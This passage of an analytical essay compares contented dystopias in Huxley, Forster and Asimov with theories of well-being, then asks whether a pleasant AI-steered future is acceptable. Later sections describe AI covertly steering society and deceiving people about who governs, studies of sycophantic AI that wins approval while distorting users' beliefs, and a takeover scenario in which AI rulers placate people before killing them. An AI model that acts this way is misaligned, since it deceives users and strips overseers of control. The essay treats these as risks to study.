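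Nobody has deceived Vashti about anything so important, but she has lost direct contact with the world and with other people. Forster writes that the Machine ignored the "imponderable bloom" of conversation, which only "a discredited philosophy" still thought essential, so she can hear her son's words without knowing whether he is sad. Loss of contact is a convincing explanation of what is missing here. Most parents would think they had lost something if they could see their children only this way, even if they later stopped noticing.

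The explanation hardly applies to the Epsilon. He has few beliefs, and the important one, that it is sunny on the roof, is true. He knows almost nothing else, but we don't pity cats for their ignorance. If we pity him, it is probably because he could have known more, and in that case our objection is to what technicians did to his abilities.

### Self-determination

The surveyor chose her job, her city and her friends, but she has no share in deciding where her society goes. The members of the Society for Humanity feel "strong enough to decide for themselves", as Asimov puts it, and they do make decisions, but the Machines have already taken these into account, so they don't change society's direction.

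A single voter in a large democracy changes almost nothing either, so the loss must be collective. Voters in a democracy can move a canal if enough of them want to, but in Asimov's world no number of voters can move it if the Machines calculate that doing so would cause harm. This explanation fits the surveyor best, and unlike the explanation from truth, it still applies if somebody tells her everything.

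Vashti is harder to classify, because no one rules her and she decides how to spend her day. Her ancestors accepted each convenience willingly. Kass (2001) argued that a free society could reach the condition of Huxley's characters in the same way, without World Controllers. In "Preventing a Brave New World", an essay he submitted to a US House subcommittee as his statement *The Ethics of Cloning*, he wrote that people want health, comfort, pleasure and peace of mind, and that if they accept one invention after another that supplies these, they can get there "without even deliberately deciding to go".

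If Kass is right, people's free choices can lead to a contented dystopia. Anyone who values only free choice has no objection to how it came about, but someone who values self-determination can object to the society that results. Each generation before Vashti's used its freedom in a way that left the next with less, until even the Central Committee could only give way to pressures it didn't understand.

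The Epsilon has no self-determination, but neither does a toddler, and toddlers can have excellent lives. Again, the trouble seems to be that he could have grown up to govern himself and somebody prevented it.

### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill offered an account of what an undeveloped mind misses. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he answered critics who called hedonism a doctrine fit for pigs by arguing that pleasures differ in quality as well as in amount. He held that one pleasure is higher than another if nearly all the people who know and can appreciate both would keep it even though it brought more discontent, and wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other. Mill thought these competent judges would favour pleasures that use the intellect, the imagination and the moral feelings.

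Mill warned against confusing happiness with contentment. A creature with few abilities is easy to satisfy, but he thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. So a satisfied population can be worse off than a dissatisfied one, though it doesn't follow that the satisfied people have bad lives.

Mill's account gives the clearest diagnosis of the Epsilon, whose makers starved his brain of oxygen. His test, which relies on the preferences of people who know both ways of life, is harder to carry out, because nobody has lived as both an Epsilon and an Alpha. Mill was right that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that the fool was more satisfied. But Huxley's Betas wouldn't agree to become Alphas either, because recordings played while they slept taught them to prefer being Betas. Mond is the best judge available, since he knows both *Othello*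 and the feelies, and he ranks *Othello* higher.

Vashti has flown over the Himalayas and pulled down the blind, so she might claim to know both sides. Mill's answer to people like her was that the capacity for nobler feelings is like a tender plant that dies if people can't exercise it, after which they turn to lower pleasures because they can't enjoy any others. But a follower of Mill can use this to disqualify anybody who disagrees, by saying that a woman who has seen mountains and prefers lectures must have lost her capacity for mountains. The argument needs separate evidence of the loss. Forster supplies some, since Kuno had to rebuild his muscles and relearn what "near" meant before he found his hills.

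The surveyor has developed her abilities, and her world needs them. Even the Machines can't replace Asimov's cotton buyers, who judge a bale by feeling a tuft, listening to it crackle and touching it with their tongues. She may lack only political ability. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill imagined a good despot who managed everything well. He thought that the minds of people who grew up under such a ruler would shrink because nothing they concluded about public affairs would make any difference.

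Mill's argument is a good one against a despot whom everybody knows about, but it works less well against covert steering. If the surveyor argues about canals and sits on committees believing that it matters, she gets much the same practice as a citizen of a real democracy. Mill's argument therefore implies that secret despotism is better for people's minds than open despotism.

### Desires that fit the cage

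The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster modelled adaptive preferences on the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he proposed a condition that a person's preferences must meet to count as autonomous. If the person strictly prefers x to y with one set of options, they should not strictly prefer y to x with another. A change in options may still change how much they care about things.

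Forster's lecturers come close to breaking this rule. They complain when the authorities abolish respirators, then find it just as stimulating to learn about the sea at second hand. In Asimov's story, Madame Szegeczowska says that Europe has become an economic appendage of the North and that "it doesn't matter". She adds that the rest of the world is welcome to its struggle. She sounds a little like the fox, although seven thousand years of war also give her a respectable reason to prefer a quiet life. The surveyor shows no sign of the problem.

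Oddly, the Epsilon passes this test, because technicians fixed his tastes before he was born and he would like running his lift whatever else was on offer. His case shows why Elster treated manipulation separately from sour grapes. Forster's officials also do something that has no parallel in the fable. They kill the strong infants, who "would have yearned for trees to climb", and so select people who suit the rooms, which means nobody has to give up wanting a tree.

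The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum discussed real cases in *Women and Human Development* (2000), including women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to compare their situation with what it could be. Nussbaum accepts that adapting desires to circumstances is sometimes harmless. A child who wants to fly like a bird, for example, gives up the wish and is probably better off. She separates harmful adaptations from harmless ones using a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be, which includes bodily health, practical reasoning and political participation.

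So we have to use her list to identify what is wrong with the women's situation. Dale Dorsey argued more generally in "Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring" (2017) that adaptation is not itself the fault. Someone who goes deaf and comes to love gardening more than concerts has adapted, but we don't think gardening does them any less good. If the Epsilon's liking for his lift is worth less than the gardener's liking for roses, the reason must be something other than adaptation.

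Dorsey's argument seems right about value, but a preference's origin still affects how much we can learn from it. Vashti's neighbours, for example, get used to mouldy fruit. When people would be content with nearly anything, their contentment is very weak evidence about the quality of what they have. A hedonist can accept this, because for a hedonist contentment doesn't have to be evidence of some further good.

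### Dignity

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama says that high-school students who get an A for essays on what is wrong with *Brave New World* answer that its people are healthy and happy but no longer human. He quotes Kass, who called them "happy slaves with a slavish happiness" and said they wouldn't care even if they knew what had happened to them.

Fukuyama sees that this raises the further question of why anyone should want to keep human nature, since it is a product of evolution and includes grief and depression. He gives what he calls an Aristotelian answer, that human nature, along with religion, is the source of our most basic values. Our verdict on Huxley's world therefore "stands or falls" with the importance we give human nature. He also worries about equality. Thomas Jefferson wrote that most of mankind had not been born with saddles on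 their backs, nor a favoured few with boots and spurs to ride them. Fukuyama asks what will happen to political rights once somebody can breed both kinds of people.

This explanation fits the Epsilon, who was more or less bred to serve. It fits the surveyor badly, because she has an ordinary human nature and the Machines treat her no worse than they treat her neighbours. Fukuyama could say that governing ourselves is part of human nature, but then he is relying on the self-determination explanation.

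Kass has the same difficulty. He says that Huxley's characters "do not read, write, think, love, or govern themselves". (This is unfair to Helmholtz, who writes, and to Lenina, who loves.) Nearly every item on this list belongs to one of the other explanations. Kass adds that people can lose all of these things and be unable to recognise the loss, which describes Vashti well.

In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, Bostrom (2005) replied to both men on behalf of people who want to use technology to improve human abilities. He distinguished dignity as moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as worthiness or excellence. The Epsilon has the same moral status as anyone else, which is why it was wrong to stunt him. Bostrom agrees that the Epsilon, like Huxley's people generally, has little dignity in the second sense, but he denies that this is an argument against enhancement.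 The State deliberately damaged the minds of most of these people, and nearly all of them learn not to want independence. In his view, they are "subhuman rather than posthuman", and the novel is about rulers who cripple people's capacities.

Bostrom is right about the plot, and Kass was wrong to treat the novel as a picture of what enhancement must lead to. But Bostrom's reply doesn't support the claim that satisfaction is enough. He says that Huxley's people would be "awful role models", however contented they are, so he and Kass largely agree about the Epsilon even though they disagree about biotechnology. His reply also fits Vashti's world less well, because he would prevent a Brave New World by letting individuals choose which technologies to use, and her ancestors seem to have done roughly that.

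In another essay, Bostrom argued that dignity as an excellence comes in degrees, and that enhancement might let people gain forms of it they now lack. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* criticized him for ignoring Aurel Kolnai, a philosopher who wrote about the experience of dignity and warned against the kind of posthuman world Bostrom imagines.

| What might be missing | The Epsilon | Vashti | The surveyor |
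|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with the truth | Hardly applies; he has few beliefs | Yes, first-hand contact | Yes, about who runs her world |
| Self-determination | Yes, but mainly because others removed his capacity for it | In part; she runs her day, but nobody steers her society | Yes, more than anyone |
| Developed abilities | Yes, more than anyone | Yes | No, except perhaps in politics |
| Desires that nobody fitted to the options | Yes, though this may not be the fault | Yes, with the same doubt | No |
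| Dignity | Yes | Yes, on Kass's account | Only if it includes self-government |

No row has a plain yes for all three people. A reader who recoils from all three societies may do so because each lacks something different, as an objective-list theorist would expect.

### What a hedonist can say

The hedonist's best reply begins with the quality of the pleasures. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) discusses the philosopher Fred Feldman's character Porky, who lives in a pigsty, enjoys sex with the pigs for many years, and never gets hurt, lonely or bored. Hardly anyone thinks Porky's life goes well compared with a normal human one. Bramble agrees, and argues that a hedonist can explain why.

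Bramble says that bodily pleasures are easy to notice, but that this doesn't make them especially pleasurable. The pleasures of love, learning and art build up slowly, spread through a person's whole experience, and direct attention elsewhere, so people underestimate how good they feel. Bramble also holds that a pleasure that merely repeats an earlier one adds nothing in itself to how well a life goes, though it may keep someone cheerful until something new comes along. If so, the sun on the roof did the Epsilon some good the first few times but has done very little since. Vashti gets new ideas but almost no love, so she misses some of the best pleasures.

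Bramble's claim about repetition is hard to accept. He considers Mary, who enjoys the same coffee every morning, and his claim implies that her later cups are valuable only for what they lead to. It would be very strange to say that her thousandth identical headache is bad only for what it leads to. But the rest of his reply is plausible, and it explains much of the recoil from Obstacle Golf in terms of pleasure alone.

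This reply defends hedonism by admitting that a satisfied person may not be doing very well, which counts against the sufficiency claim. Porky feels good and is presumably pleased with his life, but Bramble still rates it low. A defender of the sufficiency claim could say that such a life is good, but not very good. Or they could agree with Chris Heathwood that Porky is well off and that we doubt it because his life lacks dignity, virtue or achievement, though Bramble calls this "an extremely large bullet to bite".

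A hedonist can add that people are no worse off for losing what they could never miss. Bramble defends the experience requirement, which holds that something can benefit or harm us only if it changes what our experiences are like. Bramble argues that otherwise events after our deaths could benefit or harm us too, and that they can't. For example, Van Gogh became enormously famous after he died, but most of us still think his life was unfortunate. Bramble grants that this isn't decisive, since later events might slightly affect how well a life went.

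The principle is a strong reason to think the Machines' secret can't harm the surveyor, because the secret never changes how anything feels to her. But the principle doesn't show that the Epsilon is unharmed. Bramble defines harming people as making their lives go worse in some respect than they otherwise would have. With enough oxygen, the same embryo would have grown into someone who could enjoy learning and perhaps love. He has lost these pleasures even though he doesn't miss them, and hedonists in particular should count that loss as a harm.

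The horror still needs explaining. In *In Defense of Happiness*, Silverstein (2000) argues that philosophers are too quick to conclude that something makes people's lives go better from the fact that they care about it. He imagines tobacco companies adding a chemical to cigarettes that makes nearly everyone crave them for their own sake, even though smoking gives no pleasure. Nearly everyone would then care about smoking, but it wouldn't do them any good.

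Silverstein then borrows a theory from Richard Brandt and Peter Railton about how people come to want things besides happiness. When acting on a desire makes people happy, the desire grows stronger, and in time they want its object for its own sake. We can extend this to rulers. Governments that lie and answer to nobody have usually brought war, prison or hunger, so people have learned to hate lies and unchecked power for their own sake. They still hate them in a story where the usual harms don't follow. On this view, Byerley's "How horrible!" is a reaction that is usually sound but mistaken about the Machines.

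This is the most persuasive part of the defence, but it has two weaknesses. First, if truth and freedom were good in themselves, they would presumably still tend to make people happy, and people would learn to love them in the same way. The theory therefore weakens our horror as evidence but does not show that the horror is mistaken. Second, the tobacco story relies on the intuition that joyless smoking is worthless, which is a bizarre case to judge. Silverstein needs a reason to trust this intuition more than the one against the experience machine.

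He also suggests that people who reject the experience machine may be responding to some other kind of value, and that a life unworthy of a human being could still go well for the person living it. That may defend hedonism as a theory of well-being, but it is less useful to a defender of the sufficiency claim, because calling a future ugly, or a waste of human abilities, means saying that it lacks something. The defender would have to insist, as welfarists do, that only well-being counts.

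The defence works best for the surveyor. Her pleasures are rich and varied, the secret never reaches her, and our horror at her case looks like a reaction to ordinary tyrants. Anyone who still thinks that she lacks something important has to reject the experience requirement or say that her world is worse without being worse for her. The defence works only partly for Vashti, who would probably feel better with more touch and fewer lectures. It is weakest for the Epsilon, because a hedonist must either admit that the Epsilon has been deprived or accept Heathwood's view of Porky.

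### Would it last?

So far we have assumed that these societies last forever. If they don't, their people won't stay satisfied, and the sufficiency claim doesn't cover them.

George Orwell doubted that a society like the one in Huxley's *Brave New World* would last. In his short essay "Prophecies of Fascism", quoted by a contributor to the online thread *What do you make of Orwell's take on "Brave New World"?*, he gave such a society no more than a couple of generations. He argued that rulers need a strict morality and an almost religious belief in themselves, so a ruling class that thought mainly about having a "good time" would lose its vitality. The Spectator's *How America influenced George Orwell* dates his round-up of Huxley's novel and three others to July 1940, shortly after France fell.

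The objection applies better to the Alphas who play Obstacle Golf than to the Controllers. Mond gave up physics to look after other people's happiness, and his morality is about as strict as Orwell could require. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Orwell later listed four ways a ruling group can fall (reproduced by Econlib): it is conquered from outside, it governs so badly that the masses revolt, it allows a strong and discontented middle group to form, or it loses its confidence and will to govern. The World State has no foreign enemies, keeps its workers content, and sends its abler malcontents to islands.

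That leaves the loss of will. Orwell, in *Freedom and Happiness*, complained that Huxley's rulers have no strong motive for staying at the top, and Mond privately suspects that life has a purpose beyond happiness. A successor with the same suspicion and less discipline might let the biologists publish. This objection doesn't apply to Asimov's Machines, which don't get bored or lose faith in their work.

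*George Orwell's Dystopian Socialism* describes Orwell's broader worry about comfort. He feared that machines would produce "a foolproof world" and "frustrate the human need for effort and creation". If people do need effort, those who live in such a world will be frustrated, so it won't be a contented dystopia. If they can lose the need, as Vashti apparently has, Orwell is making Mill's complaint about undeveloped abilities.

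A better argument for fragility is that these societies struggle to correct mistakes. To correct one, somebody has to notice it, be free to say so, and have the power to change things. Vashti's neighbours stop noticing faults, and committees pass their complaints around in a circle. Mond suppresses research that might upset people, including research that his successors may need. Asimov's Machines are far better informed, but Hiram Mackenzie, who governs the North, explains that they reject any figure that doesn't fit with everything else they know. If someone tells a Machine that Iowa's average July temperature is 57 degrees Fahrenheit, it refuses to give an answer. Mackenzie regards this as a safeguard, but the figure might be true after a huge volcanic eruption, when Iowa's farmers would especially need an answer.

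Catching errors could matter a great deal even to a strict hedonist. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a closed society has satisfaction of 8 out of 10 and a 1 per cent chance each year of a fatal error that it fails to catch. An open society is more quarrelsome, with satisfaction of 7, but it catches nine out of ten of these errors, so its yearly risk is 0.1 per cent.

| | Satisfaction | Yearly risk of collapse | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 500 years | Average lifetime |
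|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed society | 8 | 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 100 years |
| Open society | 7 | 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 1,000 years |

The open society is an eighth less satisfied but lasts ten times as long on average. A hedonist should easily prefer it, and therefore want a free press, honest history and elections that can remove a government.

This makes truth and self-rule useful in the way that fire insurance is useful. Nobody wants insurance for its own sake, and a person who knew that their house would never burn down would have no reason to buy it. The same reasoning would favour the Machines if they caught errors better than voters do, with a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent. This reasoning also does not require everyone to know the truth, since a few engineers who understood the whole of Vashti's Machine might have kept it running without her ever hearing of them.

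People who dislike these worlds can find out what they value by imagining that a source they fully trust guarantees the surveyor's world will never fail and everyone in it will always be satisfied. If the guarantee removes their objection, they wanted truth and self-rule in case things went wrong. If they would still want her to know who runs her world and to have some say in it, they think truth and self-rule are good in themselves.

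## Should these reactions guide judgments about a pleasant future steered by AI?

Asimov's Machines come closer than Huxley's Controllers to what many writers on AI expect. In the future that worries them, people are healthy, rich and mostly pleased with their lives, like the surveyor in Capital City, while AI systems decide where society goes. Nobody can guarantee that such a future would last. Most of these writers want to avoid it, though they disagree about what would be wrong with it. A few philosophers and AI researchers have defended a similar future.

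### Desired dystopias

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) classes some futures that people would want as existential catastrophes, the same category as human extinction, because they permanently destroy humanity's potential. He writes that a civilization can survive and still be "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". According to the EA Forum's entry on dystopias, he sorts such worlds by who wants them. An enforced dystopia, such as Orwell's, is one that only some of its people want, while a desired dystopia is one that most of its people want.

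Ord's examples include a world whose people never recognise a great injustice they are committing, and one whose people replace themselves with machines that turn out to feel nothing. The EA Forum entry describes a similar case from Bostrom, in which people hand over more and more work to AI agents or digital copies of themselves. The agents and copies build an immensely complex civilization and may insist that their lives are worth living, but none of them is conscious.

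Someone who thinks satisfaction is enough for a good future can agree that both worlds are catastrophes. Nobody in Bostrom's world is satisfied, because nobody in it feels anything, and the victims of an unrecognised injustice are presumably not satisfied either. A "desired dystopia" is nearly worthless by definition, so the term doesn't show whether contented worlds in general are bad. We would still need an argument that a particular pleasant world is one.

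The answer depends partly on how much value a world must lack to count as a dystopia. The EA Forum entry says that a dystopia lacks most value, and notes that which worlds qualify therefore depends on the moral theory. Suppose everyone, forever, had the quality of life that the most privileged people in rich countries have now. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might call this a dystopia, because a world designed to produce pleasure could contain enormously more. So even a strict hedonist can object to a contented future because its people could have been much happier.

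The philosopher William MacAskill has developed this thought furthest, in the essay series "Better Futures" (2025). In one essay, "No Easy Eutopia", he and Fin Moorhouse describe a common-sense utopia with plenty of everything, a great deal of freedom and very little suffering. They argue that a single moral mistake could still prevent this society from achieving most of what it otherwise might. For example, it might create vast numbers of conscious digital beings and treat them badly.

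MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and that the future achieves only a tenth of its possible value if it does. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points, whereas making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

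MacAskill's argument is compatible with the sufficiency claim, which leaves room for better futures. But it is a strong reason not to make a future permanent merely because it is good. The argument also doesn't depend on revulsion. Almost everyone would like a common-sense utopia, so if he is right, people who feel no disgust at a future can infer little from that about how much value it lacks.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks whether existential catastrophe should be defined by lost potential or by lost expected value, which is what the future is worth on average given the chances of each outcome. The choice matters here because a comfortable world under AI that rules out anything better has lost potential, but it may have raised the expected value if the likely alternative was a ruinous war, as Mond would argue in defence of the World State.

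### Vashti's shoelaces

In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell recommends "The Machine Stops" as a picture of what could happen if machines did all the useful work. He calls the loss of purpose and skill "another disaster", alongside nuclear war and climate change. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he compares it to the endless cruise in *WALL-E*. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, because otherwise everything would fall apart. He thinks the habit of learning might decay very quickly once machines can keep things going.

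He may underrate how often people learn things for their own sake. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, yet millions of people still study the game. But most of them chose chess because they enjoy it, whereas schools teach arithmetic even to children who don't want to learn it. Parents might stop insisting on arithmetic if nobody needed it.

Stuart Russell wants to build machines whose only purpose is to realise human preferences. They would start out uncertain about those preferences and learn them mainly from what people do. Russell argues that people do not want to be enfeebled in the long run, so such a machine would sometimes decline to help, just as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces.

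Forster's Vashti is a problem for this plan, because a machine that learned from her behaviour would conclude that she wants her room, her buttons and no visitors. Consulting her ancestors wouldn't help much, since each generation chose the next convenience. A machine that made her walk along the railway platform against her wishes would be acting on a view about what is good for her, as Mond does, though with the opposite aim. Stuart Russell can answer that people's considered wishes differ from their habits, and that most parents want their children to grow up capable. But for that answer to work, the machine has to start refusing to do things for people early, while somebody still has those wishes.

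The interview also considers AI systems in the Epsilon's position. The interviewer suggests that if AI systems were conscious, engineers could make them extremely happy whenever they satisfied human preferences. Stuart Russell says this still doesn't seem right, because nobody would want a human being to take "happy drugs" and be content as a servant for ever. If he is right about the machines, a future in which every person and every machine was satisfied might still be objectionable. But his reason is an intuition about a human servant, and people may pity a drugged human more readily than a machine that never wanted anything else.

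In *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), the legal scholar Joshua Krook thinks the danger would remain even if the AI acted in humanity's best interests. He compares living under such an AI to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for somebody who can't make them well. In his view, once an AI chooses jobs, partners and policies better than people do, people can either decide for themselves and do worse, or submit and become what he calls "happy slaves". He holds that no reward could compensate them for losing their autonomy.

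Krook supports this with the example of American slavery. Slaveholders said their slaves were the happiest people in the world, and Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Krook concludes that people without freedom can't be truly happy. But Douglass was correcting a lie about miserable people, which tells us little about people who really are satisfied. And if Krook is right, the unfree future he fears wouldn't be a contented one, so it couldn't count against the sufficiency claim.

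His account of how people would come under an AI guardian is more persuasive. Each decision they hand over makes sense at the time but leaves them with less practice at deciding. A court can end a real conservatorship if the person recovers, but people under an AI guardian would become less capable the longer the arrangement lasted, and no court would have authority over the guardian.

### What is left to do

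Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) supposes that technology has solved every practical problem and that people have used it wisely, then asks what would still be worth doing. If machines did all the paid work, people could fill their time with hobbies, but technology could also remove the reasons for many of them. Nobody would need to exercise if a drug kept them fit, or to study if a device could put the knowledge into their brain.

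Bostrom thinks a good deal would remain, including pleasure and absorbing experiences of beauty or understanding. People could do things for their own sake, or give themselves artificial purposes, such as winning a game without using a machine that would win it for them. Other purposes would come from traditions and from what other people want. He is far more hopeful than Huxley, whose Savage would probably object that dangers aren't real if people can switch them off.

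The purposes that come from other people seem the safest of these. A mother who wants a letter from her son doesn't want a better one from a machine. Politics may be partly like this. If the people of a town want to decide for themselves where their canal goes, no AI can do that for them, even if it would choose a better route. So a solved world still has room for some self-government. But Bostrom's utopians would have to want it, and many voters today would be happy with a well-placed canal even if they had no say in the route.

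### Two defences of machine rule

Defenders of rule by machine usually compare it with existing governments, which start wars and imprison their critics. This is fairer than comparing it with an ideal democracy.

In "Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine" (2012), Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagine a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts. It leaves people alone until one of them is certain to do something like murder, and then changes that person's mind without their noticing. Savulescu and Persson argue that people would be almost completely free, and that preventing such harm would justify the small loss of freedom. They also think somebody could choose to live under the machine without losing any autonomy, much as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. Tegmark's "protector god" scenario is similar but more ambitious.

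This is a good argument for very limited covert steering. Few people plan to commit murder, so the machine would almost never interfere with their plans for their lives. But it is hard to keep the steering limited. Asimov's Machines also began with a rule against harm, and they ended up arranging for their critics to lose their jobs. Savulescu and Persson restrict their machine to preventing grave wrongs, but someone or something still has to decide which wrongs are grave.

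The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny" in a paper from the same year. It would be somewhat smarter than people and have access to surveillance systems and robots worldwide. It would work to end disease and scarcity, and would stop anyone from building a more powerful AI before people understood the risks. As safeguards, it would avoid doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance, and it would have to give up power within two hundred years.

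Like Mond, Goertzel argues from risk, but he doesn't claim that people are incapable of governing themselves. His safeguards are weaker than they sound. Only the Nanny could estimate what a majority would oppose if they knew about it, and Goertzel wanted it to hand power to a more intelligent AI rather than back to people. He does at least treat permanence and secrecy as drawbacks, which Susan Calvin doesn't.

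The philosopher Sven Nyholm defends less human control for a different reason, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) explains. He argues that self-control is usually good but control over others can be slavery, so some forms of control over AI might be wrong. If he is right, we can't assume that more human power over machines always makes a future better, though that alone is not a reason to let machines hold power over people.

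### What carries over from the novels

An AI that ran society would not need the Epsilons of *Brave New World*, because robots could operate the lifts. It could cure diseases instead of handing out soma, and help people enjoy string quartets as easily as Obstacle Golf. Much of the revulsion against the novel's society therefore does not apply to a future of this kind.

Something close to Byerley's worry does carry over. Chin and colleagues define being in control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. They add that someone can have control at one level but not at another. The surveyor, for example, runs her own life but has no share in setting her society's direction.

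Chin and colleagues also summarise the philosopher Adam Bales's three forms of disempowerment. AI systems can dominate people, as Williamson's humanoids do when they take away the door knobs. AI systems can also incapacitate people by undermining their power to get what they want, roughly as has happened to Kuno's neighbours. Or they can disenfranchise people by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. The surveyor is only disenfranchised, which is the easiest of the three to combine with a pleasant life and probably the easiest to miss.

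Covert steering by AI would be worse than Mond's rule in two ways. The AI would deceive people about who is in charge, which Mond doesn't do. It would also begin with adults who already have aims of their own, whereas the Controllers formed their citizens' aims from the embryo stage onwards.

Because of this second difference, desire theories have a clear objection to such a future, even though they struggle to find fault with Lenina's life. Many people alive today want their votes to count. If an AI secretly kept those votes from changing anything important, their desire would go unfulfilled, even if they never found out. They would be like the mother who wants her son to be safe at sea and wrongly believes that he is.

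The objection might fade with time. Children who grew up under a steering AI might not care about governing themselves, and a simple desire theory would then give no grounds for objecting on their behalf. On that theory, only the transition would be bad. Someone who thinks the result is bad too has to appeal to one of the other explanations, such as the value of self-determination itself.

The contented dystopias give little reason to object to AI steering that is open and that people agree to. A country might vote to follow an AI's advice on its budget for ten years, publish the advice, and then vote again. Nobody would be deceived, and people who cared about deciding for themselves would have voted on the arrangement. Forster's warning that people can lose a skill they stop practising would still apply.

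### Thumbs up

Supporters of such an arrangement would point out that people were happy with it. In the World State, this is decent evidence that the conditioning works. With an AI, it may be much weaker evidence that the system is working, because companies train their systems partly on whether users like the answers. This training reinforces any answer that people approve of, even if they approve only because it flatters them, so the system learns to produce the same approval that is used as evidence that it works.

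Suppose, for illustration, that 95 per cent of people would say they were satisfied with a system that served them well, and 90 per cent would say so of one that served them badly, because it was good at keeping them pleased. If someone thought the two systems equally likely, hearing one person say they were satisfied would raise the probability that the system serves people well from 50 to only 51 per cent. If the system couldn't influence what people said, and only 40 per cent of badly served people said they were satisfied, the same report would raise the probability to 70 per cent.

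Research on today's AI assistants suggests that people's approval of an AI can mislead even someone who cares only about satisfaction. People can approve of an AI without being pleased with their lives, and neither reaction shows that their satisfaction will last. A defender of the sufficiency claim can reply that if people are satisfied, no further evidence is needed, but would still need evidence that people are satisfied and will remain so.

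Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from about a week in December 2025. They looked for those that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, replacing their moral judgments, or leading them to act against their own values. They don't count deference as harmful in itself, since children defer to parents and adults sometimes choose to defer to others. Severe cases were rare. In the most common type, the AI might badly distort a user's picture of reality, and this occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

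The team then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with at least moderate potential for it got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. They were well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice and showed signs of regret, for example after sending a message it had written for them. So bad ratings revealed the problem only after users had noticed it themselves.

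These comparisons are limited because people choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues accept that the pattern could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They also tested a preference model, which is used in training to predict which answers people will like. Selecting answers by its scores barely changed how often the answers were disempowering. Training may therefore push AI towards such answers less strongly than users' ratings suggest, although the preference model didn't discourage them either.

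Experiments give better evidence about causes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed their actions or did not. Those who talked to the flattering AI were about 25 per cent more convinced they had been in the right, and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality and said they were more likely to use it again. Participants often described flattering systems as "objective" or "fair", so many evidently believed they had got an independent opinion.

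The comparison AI in that experiment disapproved of what people had done, so some of the difference may come from being criticised. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral AI instead. In the longest of its five studies, 1,364 people either talked to an AI about personal matters every other day for three weeks or used no AI. Those with the flattering AI felt better after the conversations than those with the neutral one, and felt that it understood them almost as well as the people in their lives did. But they were less satisfied with their real social life (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), even though they spent just as much time with other people.

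The gap of 0.19 points is small and three weeks is a short time, but the result should worry someone who thinks satisfaction is enough, because people liked the AI while liking the rest of their lives slightly less. In another of these studies, 500 people tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging AIs, and 54.6 per cent chose the flattering one as the AI they most wanted to keep talking to. A company that followed their preference would supply the kind of AI that had lowered people's satisfaction with their friends.

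People may be reacting partly to an AI's tone. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared personas created by giving one AI model different instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong answer, the persona told to put accuracy first ended up correct 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the model without special instructions and 8.7 per cent for the most flattering persona. Yet among 200 people who discussed political questions with one of the personas, the accurate one scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, and the model without special instructions scored 4.41. The researchers can't tell whether people disliked being contradicted or the way the persona contradicted them. If the problem was only tone, a more tactful AI could be both accurate and popular.

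Neither of the two flattering personas in this study got significantly better ratings than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users a great deal. Some people also see through flattery or dislike it. In online discussions of ChatGPT's praise of its users, about 9.5 per cent expressed serious concern and about 10 per cent were positive, according to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026). One user was sure that a project would succeed until learning that the praise was just how the system behaved.

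A chatbot that takes a user's side in a quarrel is very different from an AI that governs a country, so the studies can't show that a governing AI would deceive people, or that people would enjoy it. But they show that people can prefer the system that serves them worse, as measured by their own later judgment or by other measures of their satisfaction. Better evidence of how well a system serves people would come from people it doesn't influence, or from criteria people set before it can change their minds about what counts as failure.

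Satisfaction is even weaker evidence of what a ruler intends. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes several ways AI might lead to the death of nearly everyone. In one story, two AI systems win a world war with the help of human allies. The survivors have pleasant, entertaining lives, and many fall in love with AI systems whose job is to placate them. Meanwhile, the rulers privately build a robot economy that doesn't need people. Nobody notices, because people no longer have the power to investigate, and the machines then use the survivors as raw material.

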